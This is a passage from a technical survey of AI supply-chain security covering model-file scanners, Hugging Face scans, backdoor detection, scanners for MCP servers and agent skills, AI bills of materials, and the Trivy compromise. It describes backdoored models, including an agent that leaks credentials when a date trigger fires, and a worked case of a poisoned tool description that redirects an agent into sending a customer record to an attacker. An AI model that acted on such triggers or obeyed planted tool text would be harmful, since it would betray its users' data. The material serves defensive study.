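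But the scanners also had trouble with real models. Qin and colleagues ran picklescan on 706 models from Hugging Face that they considered benign, and it flagged 177 (25.1%). Fickling flagged nearly all of the models it could scan. ModelScan flagged only about 4%, but it again failed to finish scanning a large share of the files. Almost all of the 706 were files for which Hugging Face had no scan result, so they may be more unusual than the average model.

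ModelScan returns exit code 0 if it found no problems, 1 if it found a problem, 2 if the scan failed, and 3 if it was given no supported files. Picklescan and ModelAudit also use 2 for a failed scan. An automated download job should accept a file only when the code is 0, because a job that rejects only code 1 will let through every file that the scanner couldn't read.

Qin and colleagues argue that the lists themselves are the problem, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Their scanner, DITTO, simulates loading a pickle and judges each import by how the file uses it. On their collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious models, DITTO detected all the malicious models and flagged 0.7% of the benign ones. The older tools did far worse, although the same team built both DITTO and the collection.

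### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues tried to improve the permitted list instead. A single list for all models will be too strict for some, because each library has its own classes and functions. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, a loader with a short permitted list, has been on by default since version 2.6. The researchers checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that this loader blocks. The language library flair switches the loader off so that its own models will work.

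PickleBall builds a separate allowlist for each library from the library's source code, which the user already trusts enough to install. It does this before examining the model. A benign pickle should need only the code that rebuilds the kind of object the library expects, so anything else in the file is suspect.

The analysis starts with the class of object that the library returns when it loads a model, and puts that class in a queue. It then takes one class at a time and follows two rules:

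- If the class has its own method for rebuilding saved objects, PickleBall permits the file to import and call the function that the method names. It adds the types of that function's arguments to the queue.
- If the class has no such method, PickleBall permits the file to import the class. It adds the class's subclasses, and the types of everything the class stores, to the queue.

Each class enters the queue only once, so the process ends. It produces a policy with one list of permitted imports and a much shorter list of permitted calls. For example, a library's `Model` class might store a `Tensor` (a grid of numbers), which a function called `read_weights_to_tensor` rebuilds. The policy would permit importing both `Model` and the function, but calling only the function. A file that tried to call a function for running system commands would fail.

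The real lists are longer. Flair's policy permits 1,186 imports and 62 calls, while models from flair imported only 34 different functions and classes and called 6. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to do damage by combining permitted functions, though they knew of no such attack.

PickleBall replaces Python's usual pickle module and enforces the policy while the model loads. If a file imports something the policy does not allow, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets many benign models load, because library users often save extra information with a model, such as training settings, that is not needed to run it. Twelve flair models loaded correctly only because of the placeholders.

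For the evaluation, the researchers chose 16 libraries and collected 252 benign models used with them. They also gathered 84 malicious models. Two earlier scanning projects had found 82 of these on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. A benign model passed if it loaded and gave the same output on a test input as it did without PickleBall.

| Tool | How it decides | Malicious models stopped (of 84) | Benign models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
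|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | forbidden list | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | forbidden list, applied while the model loads | 44 | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | one permitted list | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | a permitted list for each library | 84 | 51 |

Both permitted-list tools stopped every malicious model, while both forbidden-list tools missed some. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and PyTorch's loader loaded 157. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library on a laptop, and enforcing it slowed loading by a median of 1.75%.

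Two versions of YOLO, a family of models for detecting objects in images, account for 44 of the 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues traced these failures to YOLO models that refer to the same code by inconsistent names. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models (96%) from the other 14 libraries, but as tested it would be close to useless for someone who works mainly with YOLO.

The comparison with PyTorch's loader probably overstates PickleBall's advantage somewhat, because the researchers deliberately picked libraries with their own model classes, where a general list does worst. The general list blocked 38% of the models in this test but caused problems in only 15% of the repositories in their wider survey. The researchers also had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand before the analysis would work.

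The malicious set consists almost entirely of models that some scanner had already caught, so it can't show how well any tool in the table would detect an attack that nobody has noticed. A permitted list should work better against such an attack because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before.

### Scans on Hugging Face

Most people who download a model rely on the hub to scan it and never run a scanner themselves. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner checks every file each time somebody changes the repository. For pickle files, the site also lists the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious.

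Several outside companies add their own results:

| Company | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Protect AI | Guardian, its commercial scanner, since October 2024 |
| JFrog | a scanner that analyses any code it finds, since March 2025 |
| Cisco | an updated version of ClamAV, its open-source antivirus program, which can now find dangerous pickles |
| VirusTotal | results from its own file-checking service, since October 2025 |

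Cisco scans every public file on the hub, including those that are not models, and has released the new ClamAV features to everyone for free. VirusTotal (2025) links each warning to a public report with the details.

The scanners differ in what they flag. Guardian treats any code that runs automatically as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had examined 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. JFrog's scanner parses the code it finds in a model and checks whether it does anything malicious, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. One company's scanner can therefore flag a model that another's passes, even when both are working correctly.

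Hugging Face warns users about unsafe files but lets them decide whether to download them. A file with no badge isn't necessarily safe, because its scan may be pending or may have failed. A company that wants to keep flagged models out has to put its own check between the hub and its developers.

Warnings are also common enough that people learn to ignore them. Qin and colleagues looked up Hugging Face's verdicts on 8,859 pickle files from popular new repositories and found 5,840 marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". About a third of the files therefore had a warning, and the researchers counted even the 21 "unsafe" ones as benign in their tests.

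JFrog (2025) analysed all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. A frequent cause was `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers use it to reach dangerous functions, but object-detection models also use it to find their own code. JFrog was announcing a rival scanner at the time, so it had an incentive to make the existing ones look bad. In its customer documentation, *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, JFrog warns that some models marked "dangerous" on Hugging Face are harmless and that some malicious ones have no such mark.

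### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate scanner could produce a figure like 96%, because malicious models are so rare that a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real detections.

Malicious models are rare, but their exact frequency is hard to measure. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) cites a scanner called MalHug, which found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about 1.3 in 10,000. The true rate would be higher if MalHug missed any.

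Suppose a hub has 2 million models, of which 1.3 in 10,000 are malicious. That makes 260 malicious models. Suppose also that a scanner finds 95% of them, which is 247, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. There are 1,999,740 harmless models, so it raises 19,997 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 80 is real. The general rule is:

*share of alarms that are real = (m × d) ÷ (m × d + (1 − m) × f)*

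Here *m* is the share of models that are malicious, *d* is the share of those that the scanner finds, and *f* is the share of harmless models that it flags. With the first two held at the assumed values, the result depends almost entirely on *f*:

| Harmless models flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 199,974 | 247 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 19,997 | 247 | 1.2% |
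| 0.1% | 2,000 | 247 | 11% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 247 | 55% |

If roughly one in 8,000 models is malicious, a scanner can wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 harmless models for half of its alarms to be real. DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%, the lowest published among the scanners that missed nothing, would produce about 14,000 false alarms. On the same assumptions, JFrog's 96% figure corresponds to a scanner that wrongly flags only 0.3% of harmless models.

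Even if the scanner found all 260 malicious models, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 1.2% to 1.3% at a 1% false-alarm rate. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 3,000 hours to check them all. New models would keep adding to the work. By Cisco's count, Hugging Face was adding one every seven seconds on average, or about 12,000 a day. At the same rates, these would include one or two malicious models and cause about 120 false alarms each day.

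False alarms are much easier to manage for a company that uses only a few models. If its developers download 200 a year, a 1% false alarm rate means two false alarms, which someone can investigate properly. Even picklescan's 25% rate on the difficult models in Qin and colleagues' test would mean about one review a week. The company can therefore reasonably use a strict scanner that would raise too many false alarms for a hub to handle, and respond to each alarm by reading the file or asking the publisher for another format.

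### Safetensors and the files around it

The best alternative to a pickle is usually safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, size and position in the file of each grid of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instructions for importing or calling anything. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have found it secure.

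Someone could still write a faulty header to trigger any bug in the program that reads the file. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, ModelAudit checks for this by confirming that the positions in the header stay within the file and by looking for suspicious or unusually large blocks of descriptive text. These risks are much narrower than those of a format that can run any function named in the file.

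The larger risk is in the files beside the weights. Some models have designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers include Python code in the repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs that code if the developer sets `trust_remote_code`, and many models come with instructions to set it. A scanner that examines only the weights will miss any malicious code in these files.

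She can treat such code like any other unfamiliar package and either read it or run the model on a machine without credentials. In both cases, she can pin the exact revision of the repository so that the publisher can't change the code later without her noticing.

Chat templates are a less obvious risk. They are small text files, or sections of a model file, that arrange a conversation into the format a model requires. They are written in a template language that can include simple logic, and a 2024 vulnerability in the library llama-cpp-python let a malicious template run code on the user's machine. The affected models used GGUF, another format that people generally consider safe. ModelAudit checks templates for this kind of code and configuration files for commands, passwords and web addresses.

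A repository that offers safetensors files may also contain pickles, because publishers often keep the old pickle when they convert a model. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. They also found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle, which holds the training settings and isn't needed to run the model. Developers can avoid these pickles by downloading only the safetensors files and the configuration, which most download tools allow.

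### Harmful behaviour in the weights

A model can do harm even if its repository contains no code. Training can give it a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or situation triggers it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained to send out credentials when the date in its instructions is in 2026. With a date in any other year, it does its job normally. Saving this model as safetensors would not remove the backdoor, because the behaviour is in the weights, which the format stores.

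The scanners for pickles and configuration files can't find this, and PickleBall explicitly excludes it. ModelAudit has a check for unusual weights. It compares the outputs in a layer and flags any whose weights are more than three standard deviations larger than average or point in a very different direction from the rest. This may work for a small image classifier. In a language model with 100,000 possible outputs, more than 100 would exceed the size threshold by chance if the sizes followed a bell curve. ModelAudit uses looser thresholds for language models and leaves the check off for them by default.

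More promising methods try to recover the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes one that uses models' tendency to memorize their training data. The method gets the suspect model to reproduce fragments of the training examples that planted the backdoor, then looks for recurring phrases. It tests these phrases on the model and ranks them by how they change its output and its attention, the mechanism that weighs different parts of a text.

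The method identified 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test on six models trained to write insecure code when triggered, it recovered a working trigger for most of them. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so the largest was much smaller than today's leading open-weight models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate reliably. A method that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. On a hub where backdoors are rare, a false alarm rate that high would make the method unusable. The method is also designed for fixed triggers and may miss triggers that depend on context, such as the date in *SilentCall*.

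Sometimes a method finds phrases related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a method on a version of Llama 2 that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results were phrases about deployment, and none of them set off the behaviour. A person investigating the model could still use these phrases as leads and try variations on them, but an automated test that flagged the model only if it produced the hateful sentence would have missed the problem.

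All of these trigger searches have to run the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that doesn't, which makes it the closest thing to a read-only scanner for backdoors. It uses a statistic calculated from the weights to rank every token (word or word fragment) in the model's vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. The researchers fixed the procedure before they created the test triggers, so they couldn't have tuned it to those triggers.

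Those tests used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with fewer than 400 million parameters. In a further test, the method failed on all 16 models whose backdoors the researchers had designed to resist it.

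## Scanners for agent tools and AI bills of materials

An AI agent runs its tools' code, but it also reads and may act on text that the tools' makers wrote. An MCP server or agent skill can therefore do harm through ordinary English, which a scanner that looks only for dangerous code will miss.

When an agent's application connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a schema for the inputs the tool accepts. The application passes the list to the language model, which uses it to choose a tool and fill in the inputs. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the model cannot check whether a description is accurate, and it normally can't see the tool's code.

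A skill is a folder containing a main file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts and reference files. `SKILL.md` begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and description, followed by instructions. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent loads these parts in stages. The agent reads the header when a session starts, reads the instructions when the user asks for something that matches the description, and runs the scripts if the instructions call for them.

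### Text that works as an attack

Suppose an attacker's MCP server offers a "security check" tool, and the tool's description includes an instruction to call it after every other tool and pass it their results. The user asks the agent to look up a customer. The model finds the record with the company's database tool, then follows the instruction and sends the record to the attacker. No program has malfunctioned, and the malicious tool's code may do nothing except receive input.

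*When MCP Servers Attack* tested a server with a poisoned description 15 times in each of ten combinations of application and model. The attack succeeded in 89.3% of attempts. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better. GPT-4o followed the poisoned description every time in an application called fast-agent but never in the code editor Cursor. Using Cursor's system prompt in fast-agent reduced the success rate from 100% to 6.7%.

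Most malicious skills found so far are less subtle. Guo and colleagues collected 703 from ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. Of these, 607 claimed that the user or the agent had to install another program first, and that program was usually the malware. Phishing emails have long used the same trick, but an agent can run the program itself. Only twelve skills attacked the agent's goals or rules. Guo and colleagues also describe a skill that added a command to a coding agent's settings, so that the attacker's code ran at the start of every later session even if nobody used the skill again.

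An attacker can also split malicious behavior between text and code. The instructions tell the agent to download a file, and a script in the folder later uses that file. A scanner that examines the instructions and the script separately may flag neither.

### From configuration files to a verdict

Cisco publishes one open-source scanner for skills and another for MCP servers, while Snyk's scanner covers both. The scanners start by finding what is installed, much as Bumblebee does when it lists MCP configurations. Snyk's looks for 13 agents and similar applications, including Claude Code, Cursor and Amazon Q.

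For each skill it has found, the scanner then reads `SKILL.md` and the files beside it. For each server, it reads the tool list and any ready-made prompts, documents and general instructions that the server offers. Cisco's server scanner can also examine source code if the user has it.

According to Cisco's *Skill Scanner*, the default scan uses fixed rules to search every file for known patterns, check the integrity of compiled Python files, and follow data through chains of shell commands. The last check might detect a command that reads a password file and passes the contents to another that sends them out. An optional check follows data through Python code in a similar way. None of these checks needs an outside service. Rules are fast and produce the same result every time, but an attacker can reword an instruction until no pattern matches it.

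A language model handles rewording better. Cisco's optional judge checks the instructions and scripts together for harmful intent. The user can run it several times and keep only the findings that appear in most runs, or have a model review all the findings and remove likely false alarms.

The judge has to decide whether the skill's purpose justifies its requests. For example, a request for a cloud key is reasonable from a skill that deploys software but not from one that formats recipes. Guo and colleagues found that model-based scanners often flag harmless skills for installing helper programs, running commands or asking for access tokens. An attacker may also have written the text the judge reads to influence its verdict.

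Cisco's skill scanner can compare the hashes of compiled programs with VirusTotal's records of known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one byte of the file changes, so this check finds only exact copies of files that somebody has already reported. It does not detect a skill whose only malicious content is its instructions.

Even a correct verdict can go out of date. A remote server's owner can change its tools at any time, and a local server may change whenever its launcher downloads a newer release. The Watchdog feature in Cisco's extension for code editors stores fingerprints of an agent's configuration files and shows the developer what changed. But a server's tool descriptions can change while the configuration that points to it stays the same. To catch that, a company would have to save each server's tool list and compare it with the next one. This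 comparison would still miss new code behind an unchanged description, so the company should also pin the exact version of each local server.

### Starting a server to inspect it

A skill is already on disk, so a scanner can read it without running anything, and Cisco says its extension examines skills' scripts and programs this way. A local MCP server is harder to inspect because it supplies its tool list only while it is running. A scanner can read the configuration file without running anything, but to get the tool list it has to start the server, which runs the server's code on the user's machine. *When MCP Servers Attack* points out that malicious startup code would run before the scan finished.

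Snyk's *Agent Scan* carries a prominent warning about this. As of May 2026, the tool shows the command for each local server and asks for permission before running it. In an automated scan, nobody can answer the prompt, so the user must set `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`. Snyk recommends a sandbox for servers the user doesn't trust. A second command, `inspect`, only prints the descriptions, but it also has to start the servers.

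The permission prompt offers limited protection because a familiar command can start a hijacked package. Ruth's agent is configured to start `example-pkg` without specifying a version, so the prompt would show her the package name she chose. If she approved it while the hijacked release was the newest, the scan could download and run the malware her team was looking for.

Cisco's *MCP Scanner* lists a `stdio` mode, which launches a local server, and a `static` mode, which reads a tool list saved earlier as a JSON file. Somebody still has to run the server once to make that file, but they can do it on a disposable machine with no credentials. Examining the source code also avoids starting the server.

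Cisco promises that "MCP tools and skill code are never executed" by its editor extension. A scanner could keep that promise and still start an MCP server to list its tools, as long as it called none of them. A team should find out how the extension gets tool descriptions before using it on a suspect laptop.

| Scanner and mode | Does it start what it inspects? | What it may send to others |
|---|---|---|
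| Cisco, skills, default | no | nothing required |
| Cisco, skills, optional checks | no | instructions and scripts to a model provider, hashes to VirusTotal, text to Cisco |
| Cisco, servers, `stdio` mode | yes | tool descriptions, if the user chooses a hosted model or Cisco's service |
| Cisco, servers, `static` mode | no | the same |
| Snyk, skills | no | the skills, to Snyk |
| Snyk, local servers | yes, after permission | agent applications, tool names and descriptions, to Snyk |

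Cisco's skill scanner uploads a file to VirusTotal only if the user turns that on. Users who choose a hosted model as the judge should assume that the provider receives the scripts. A local model avoids this, and Cisco's *A tool to scan MCP servers and tools for security findings* explains how to connect one to the MCP server scanner. Cisco says its editor extension transmits no source code.

Snyk's tool needs an account and does part of its analysis on Snyk's servers. Only the code that runs on the laptop is public. A company's own skills may describe internal systems and procedures, so it should decide whether it is willing to share them with Snyk. Snyk states that it does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls.

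### Detection rates for malicious skills

Guo and colleagues ran the largest test with verified attacks. They used a model to generate malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in a sandbox, and kept the 3,214 that worked as designed. They added the 703 from ClawHub and 27 samples made for testing tools, for a total of 3,944 malicious skills, and compared these with 4,000 benign ones. Two later studies tested Cisco's scanner on other collections. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller set, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined skills from several public sources.

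| Study | Scanner | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Cisco, rules only | 35.6% of 3,944 | 9.6% of 4,000 |
| Guo and colleagues | Cisco with GPT-5.4-mini | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
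| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default | 91% of 80 | 55% of 60 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, local checks | 2.5% of 839 | 1.1% of 545 |

Without a language model, Cisco's scanner found from 2.5% to 91% of the malicious skills. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers used it. Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if it raised any alert. Wang and colleagues counted only high- or critical-severity alerts. They also gave the scanner only the skill's main text, without the scripts, where its rules would have detected more.

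Adding a judge greatly improved detection in Guo and colleagues' test, but false alarms rose from 384 to 1,465. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, the judge was a small local model, and the scanner did worse on both detection and false alarms. The tests differ in other ways too, but a small local model chosen for privacy may not match a hosted one.

Text-only attacks were the hardest to find. Cisco's rules caught 18.7% of them, compared with 46.9% of attacks in code and 72.0% of attacks split between text and code. With the judge, the detection rate for text-only attacks rose to 83.1%.

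As with model files, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Guo and colleagues cite an audit in which Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub. If each was in a different skill, about 1.9% of the skills were malicious. At the rates in the table, Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4-mini would flag about 70 of the 76 malicious skills and about 1,430 harmless ones, so one alarm in 21 would be real. Snyk's scanner would raise about 100 alarms, one in five of them real, but would miss 54 malicious skills.

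Snyk's scanner looks much better on attacks that have already happened. It found 77.2% of the 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. VirusTotal found 87.9% of them, though it found only 21.6% of the full set. Two accounts had uploaded 81% of the 703 skills, and most delivered malware in the same way. VirusTotal caught nearly all of those but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A company that chose a scanner by its record on ClawHub would be well protected mainly against a repeat of the same campaigns.

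Running several scanners helps less than one might hope because they seldom agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. The marketplace's final verdicts can't be used to determine which scanner was right, because a language model produced nearly all of them after seeing the scanners' results.

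Truong-Le and colleagues got better results by running skills instead of only reading them. In their system, an agent tries out each skill in a sandbox, recording dangerous steps instead of carrying them out, and language models then assess the evidence. The system found 68 of the 80 malicious skills, the same number as Cisco's scanner with Qwen3 8B, but raised 5 false alarms instead of 40. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their system used a much larger model. But with the same models and no sandbox evidence or rule matches, it missed 26 malicious skills and raised 21 false alarms, so running the skills probably accounts for much of the improvement.

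Developers' own figures tend to be higher. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) introduces the scanner SkillFortify and reports that it detected 250 of 270 malicious skills with no false alarms on 270 benign ones. The developers generated the benign skills to contain nothing malicious, and they acknowledge that real ones would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues found that SkillFortify detected 25.3% of malicious skills and flagged 49.9% of benign ones, though they again gave it only each skill's main text.

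*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.98 for AI-Infra-Guard with the strongest models. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real, and 1 is perfect. Guo and colleagues measured 0.856 with GPT-5.4-mini on their own collection. Developers have an incentive to report good results for their own tools and poor results for rival ones. *SkillSentry* (2026), which presents a competitor to Cisco's scanner, reports a false-alarm rate of 53.68% for that scanner when it uses a language model. Guo and colleagues found a lower but still high rate of 36.6%.

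### Detection rates for MCP servers

The evidence on servers is more limited. *When MCP Servers Attack* tested mcp-scan, which later became Snyk's Agent Scan, on 120 malicious servers generated for the study, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. It flagged four, all of which had poisoned descriptions. The tool mostly checked descriptions, so it had little chance of finding malicious startup code. The test included no benign servers, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and Snyk has since changed the tool.

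*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner using only its ten sets of fixed rules. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server carried out an attack and 16.3% of the other sessions, so an alarm was essentially no evidence of an attack. Some of the other sessions may have involved tampered servers whose attacks failed, in which case a few of the false alarms were arguably correct. The scanner checked only the tool list, and it missed reworded instructions and attacks that changed the code but not the description.

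Adding a strong judge doesn't solve the second problem. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4 on 130 servers with accidental vulnerabilities and 130 that two experts had checked and found free of such flaws. It flagged 35 of the vulnerable servers and 32 of the others. The judge often flagged tools that were powerful for good reason, and it couldn't detect flaws in how the code handled its inputs. For example, one server took a project number from a web address and used it in a file path without checking that it was a number. An attacker could use this to read other files, but the tool's description mentioned only project messages. The test covered only accidental vulnerabilities, so it doesn't measure how well the scanner finds deliberately malicious servers.

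### Fields for models and datasets

An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software packages. The two main standards are CycloneDX, which added fields for them in version 1.5 in 2023, and SPDX, which did so in version 3.0 in 2024.

| Subject | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | name, version, supplier, licence, file hashes | much the same |
| Model design | task, architecture, inputs and outputs | type of model, field of use, training settings |
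| Training | learning method, datasets | description of the training, links to datasets |
| Results and limits | performance, technical limitations, ethical considerations | performance, limitations, safety risk, energy use |
| Datasets | contents, sensitive data, who is responsible for them | size, collection method, known biases, personal information |

Most of these fields are optional. The model's publisher fills them in, or a program copies them from the model card, which is the publisher's description on the download page. Someone who has fine-tuned another company's model may not know what the original was trained on and can only repeat what that company disclosed. SPDX allows for this by accepting "no assertion" as well as "yes" or "no" in its field on sensitive personal information.

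A buyer can verify only some of this. The hash shows whether a file is the one the document describes, and the buyer can repeat a performance test if the publisher explains it well enough. But nobody can work out a complete list of training datasets from the weights, so that field depends on the publisher's honesty and record-keeping. The credential-stealing agent in *SilentCall* could have a bill of materials that gives the correct name, licence and hash but doesn't reveal its backdoor.

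An AI bill of materials is still useful when a problem turns up later. If a dataset proves to be poisoned, a company with good records can search for every model whose bill of materials lists it, just as it would search for software that uses a hijacked package.

### One vulnerable package and two credentials

koda-ai-studio's *agent-bom* tries to show what an attacker could reach through each component, which a list of components doesn't show. It connects agents to their MCP servers, the servers to their packages, and both to the credentials they use. It can export its results in CycloneDX and SPDX formats. Its sample data includes a Document Intake Agent that uses an MCP server called `document-tools`, which depends on pillow 9.0.0, a Python imaging library.

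That version of pillow is vulnerable to CVE-2023-4863, a flaw in the code that decodes WebP images. A specially made image could let an attacker run code in the program that opens it. Pillow's developers fixed the flaw in 10.0.1, so a scanner that matches version ranges will flag 9.0.0. Suppose the server's configuration also names two credentials, a database password and a key for the company's file storage.

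| Link | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| agent to `document-tools` | the agent's MCP configuration | whether the agent has ever used the server |
| `document-tools` to pillow 9.0.0 | the server's list of packages | whether the server opens WebP images with it |
| pillow 9.0.0 to the vulnerability | the advisory's version range | whether an attacker can get an image to the server |
| `document-tools` to the credentials | their names in the configuration | whether they still work and what they allow |

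An agent that takes in documents from customers may well receive images from strangers, so the third unknown is a serious concern here. Code running inside the server could read both credentials. A flaw that could only crash the server would not put them at risk, and agent-bom leaves credentials out of its results for such flaws.

The tool records the names of credentials but not their values, and koda-ai-studio describes discovery and ordinary scans as read-only by default. Dashed lines in the tool's diagrams mark links it inferred rather than observed, and the company warns that a complete path doesn't prove anyone has exploited the flaw. There seem to be no published measurements of how often the inferred links are right.

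The chain is most useful for deciding what to fix first. The company should upgrade pillow in `document-tools` now, but the same version could wait until next week in a script that resizes the developer's own photographs on a machine with no credentials. If the server won't work with the newer version, the company can stop it from accepting WebP files and replace the storage key with one that opens only the folder the agent needs.

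## When the scanner itself is compromised

Scanners attract attackers because they run on every laptop or in every build, often update themselves to recognize new threats, and read files that tend to sit beside passwords and keys. An attacker who takes over a popular scanner doesn't have to trick anyone into installing the altered copy, because thousands of machines will download and run it automatically.

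A read-only scanner is no safer in this respect. "Read-only" describes how the genuine program treats the files it inspects, but an attacker can replace that program with an altered copy that behaves differently. The copy runs with all the user's permissions. Bumblebee skips the `.ssh` folder because Perplexity wrote it that way, and nothing else on the laptop would stop an altered copy from opening the folder.

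### The attack on Trivy

Trivy is an open-source vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test and publish software. They usually add it through two GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for such jobs), `trivy-action` and `setup-trivy`. The same pipelines often hold the credentials for publishing the project's releases.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and took a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), states that replacing them took a few days. An attacker whose old token still worked could have used it in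 those days to copy the new secrets.

The attackers came back on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. They moved 76 of the 77 tags on `trivy-action`, and all seven on `setup-trivy`, to code that stole credentials. Most people refer to an action by a tag, a label such as `0.34.0` that points to one saved state of the code, so a pipeline that had used the same version number for months got different code the next time it ran. The attackers also used Trivy's release process to publish a malicious version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4.

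The altered action stole secrets first and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. On a developer's own computer, the malicious scanner also installed a small program that kept checking for further instructions and remained even if the developer deleted Trivy.

Aqua Security attributes the attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group known for breaking into cloud systems. Part of the evidence is a label inside the malware, which could be a false lead, but the malware also resembles the group's earlier tools.

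The Trivy team discovered the attack at about 20:38 and removed version 0.69.4 within an hour. The last altered tags stayed up until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers used separately stolen credentials for Docker Hub, a site for sharing container images, to publish two more malicious versions. That evening they also made some of Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

### From Trivy to Checkmarx and LiteLLM

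Checkmarx, which also sells security scanners, was compromised next. Its *Supply Chain Security Incident Update* (2026) names Trivy as the likely source of the credentials that let attackers into its GitHub repositories. On 23 March the attackers altered two of the company's GitHub actions, one of which runs KICS, its open-source scanner for configuration files. They also published malicious versions of two of its editor extensions on Open VSX, a marketplace for editors similar to VS Code. The copies on Microsoft's marketplace were unaffected. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, the KICS repository went offline shortly after a user reported the problem.

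*TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) found that attackers had compromised all 91 tags of the other Checkmarx action, not just version 2.3.28 as early reports suggested. A team that searched only for that version could have missed the other 90.

The next day the campaign reached LiteLLM, which connects programs to many companies' models. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* shows that the pipeline's script installed the newest version of Trivy without comparing it with a known checksum. The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The Python security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) attributes the uploads to a token exposed through Trivy, and LiteLLM believes the same.

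| Component | Malicious copies available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| `trivy-action` | 19 March 17:43 to 20 March 05:40 | 12 hours |
| `setup-trivy` | 19 March, 17:43 to 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 to 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy images 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 | 22 March 15:43 to 23 March 01:40 | 10 hours |
| Checkmarx extensions on Open VSX | 23 March, 02:53 to 15:41 | 13 hours |
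| Checkmarx actions | 23 March, 12:58 to 16:50 | 4 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, from 10:39 | about 40 minutes |

The projects' own figures may be too narrow for some users. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected Trivy images, including the one labelled `latest`, during a period of more than three days, from the evening of 19 March to the early hours of 23 March. LiteLLM likewise tells people to check any installation up to 16:00 on 24 March, although PyPI had quarantined the packages hours earlier. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that PyPI and LiteLLM had finished deleting them by 16:00.

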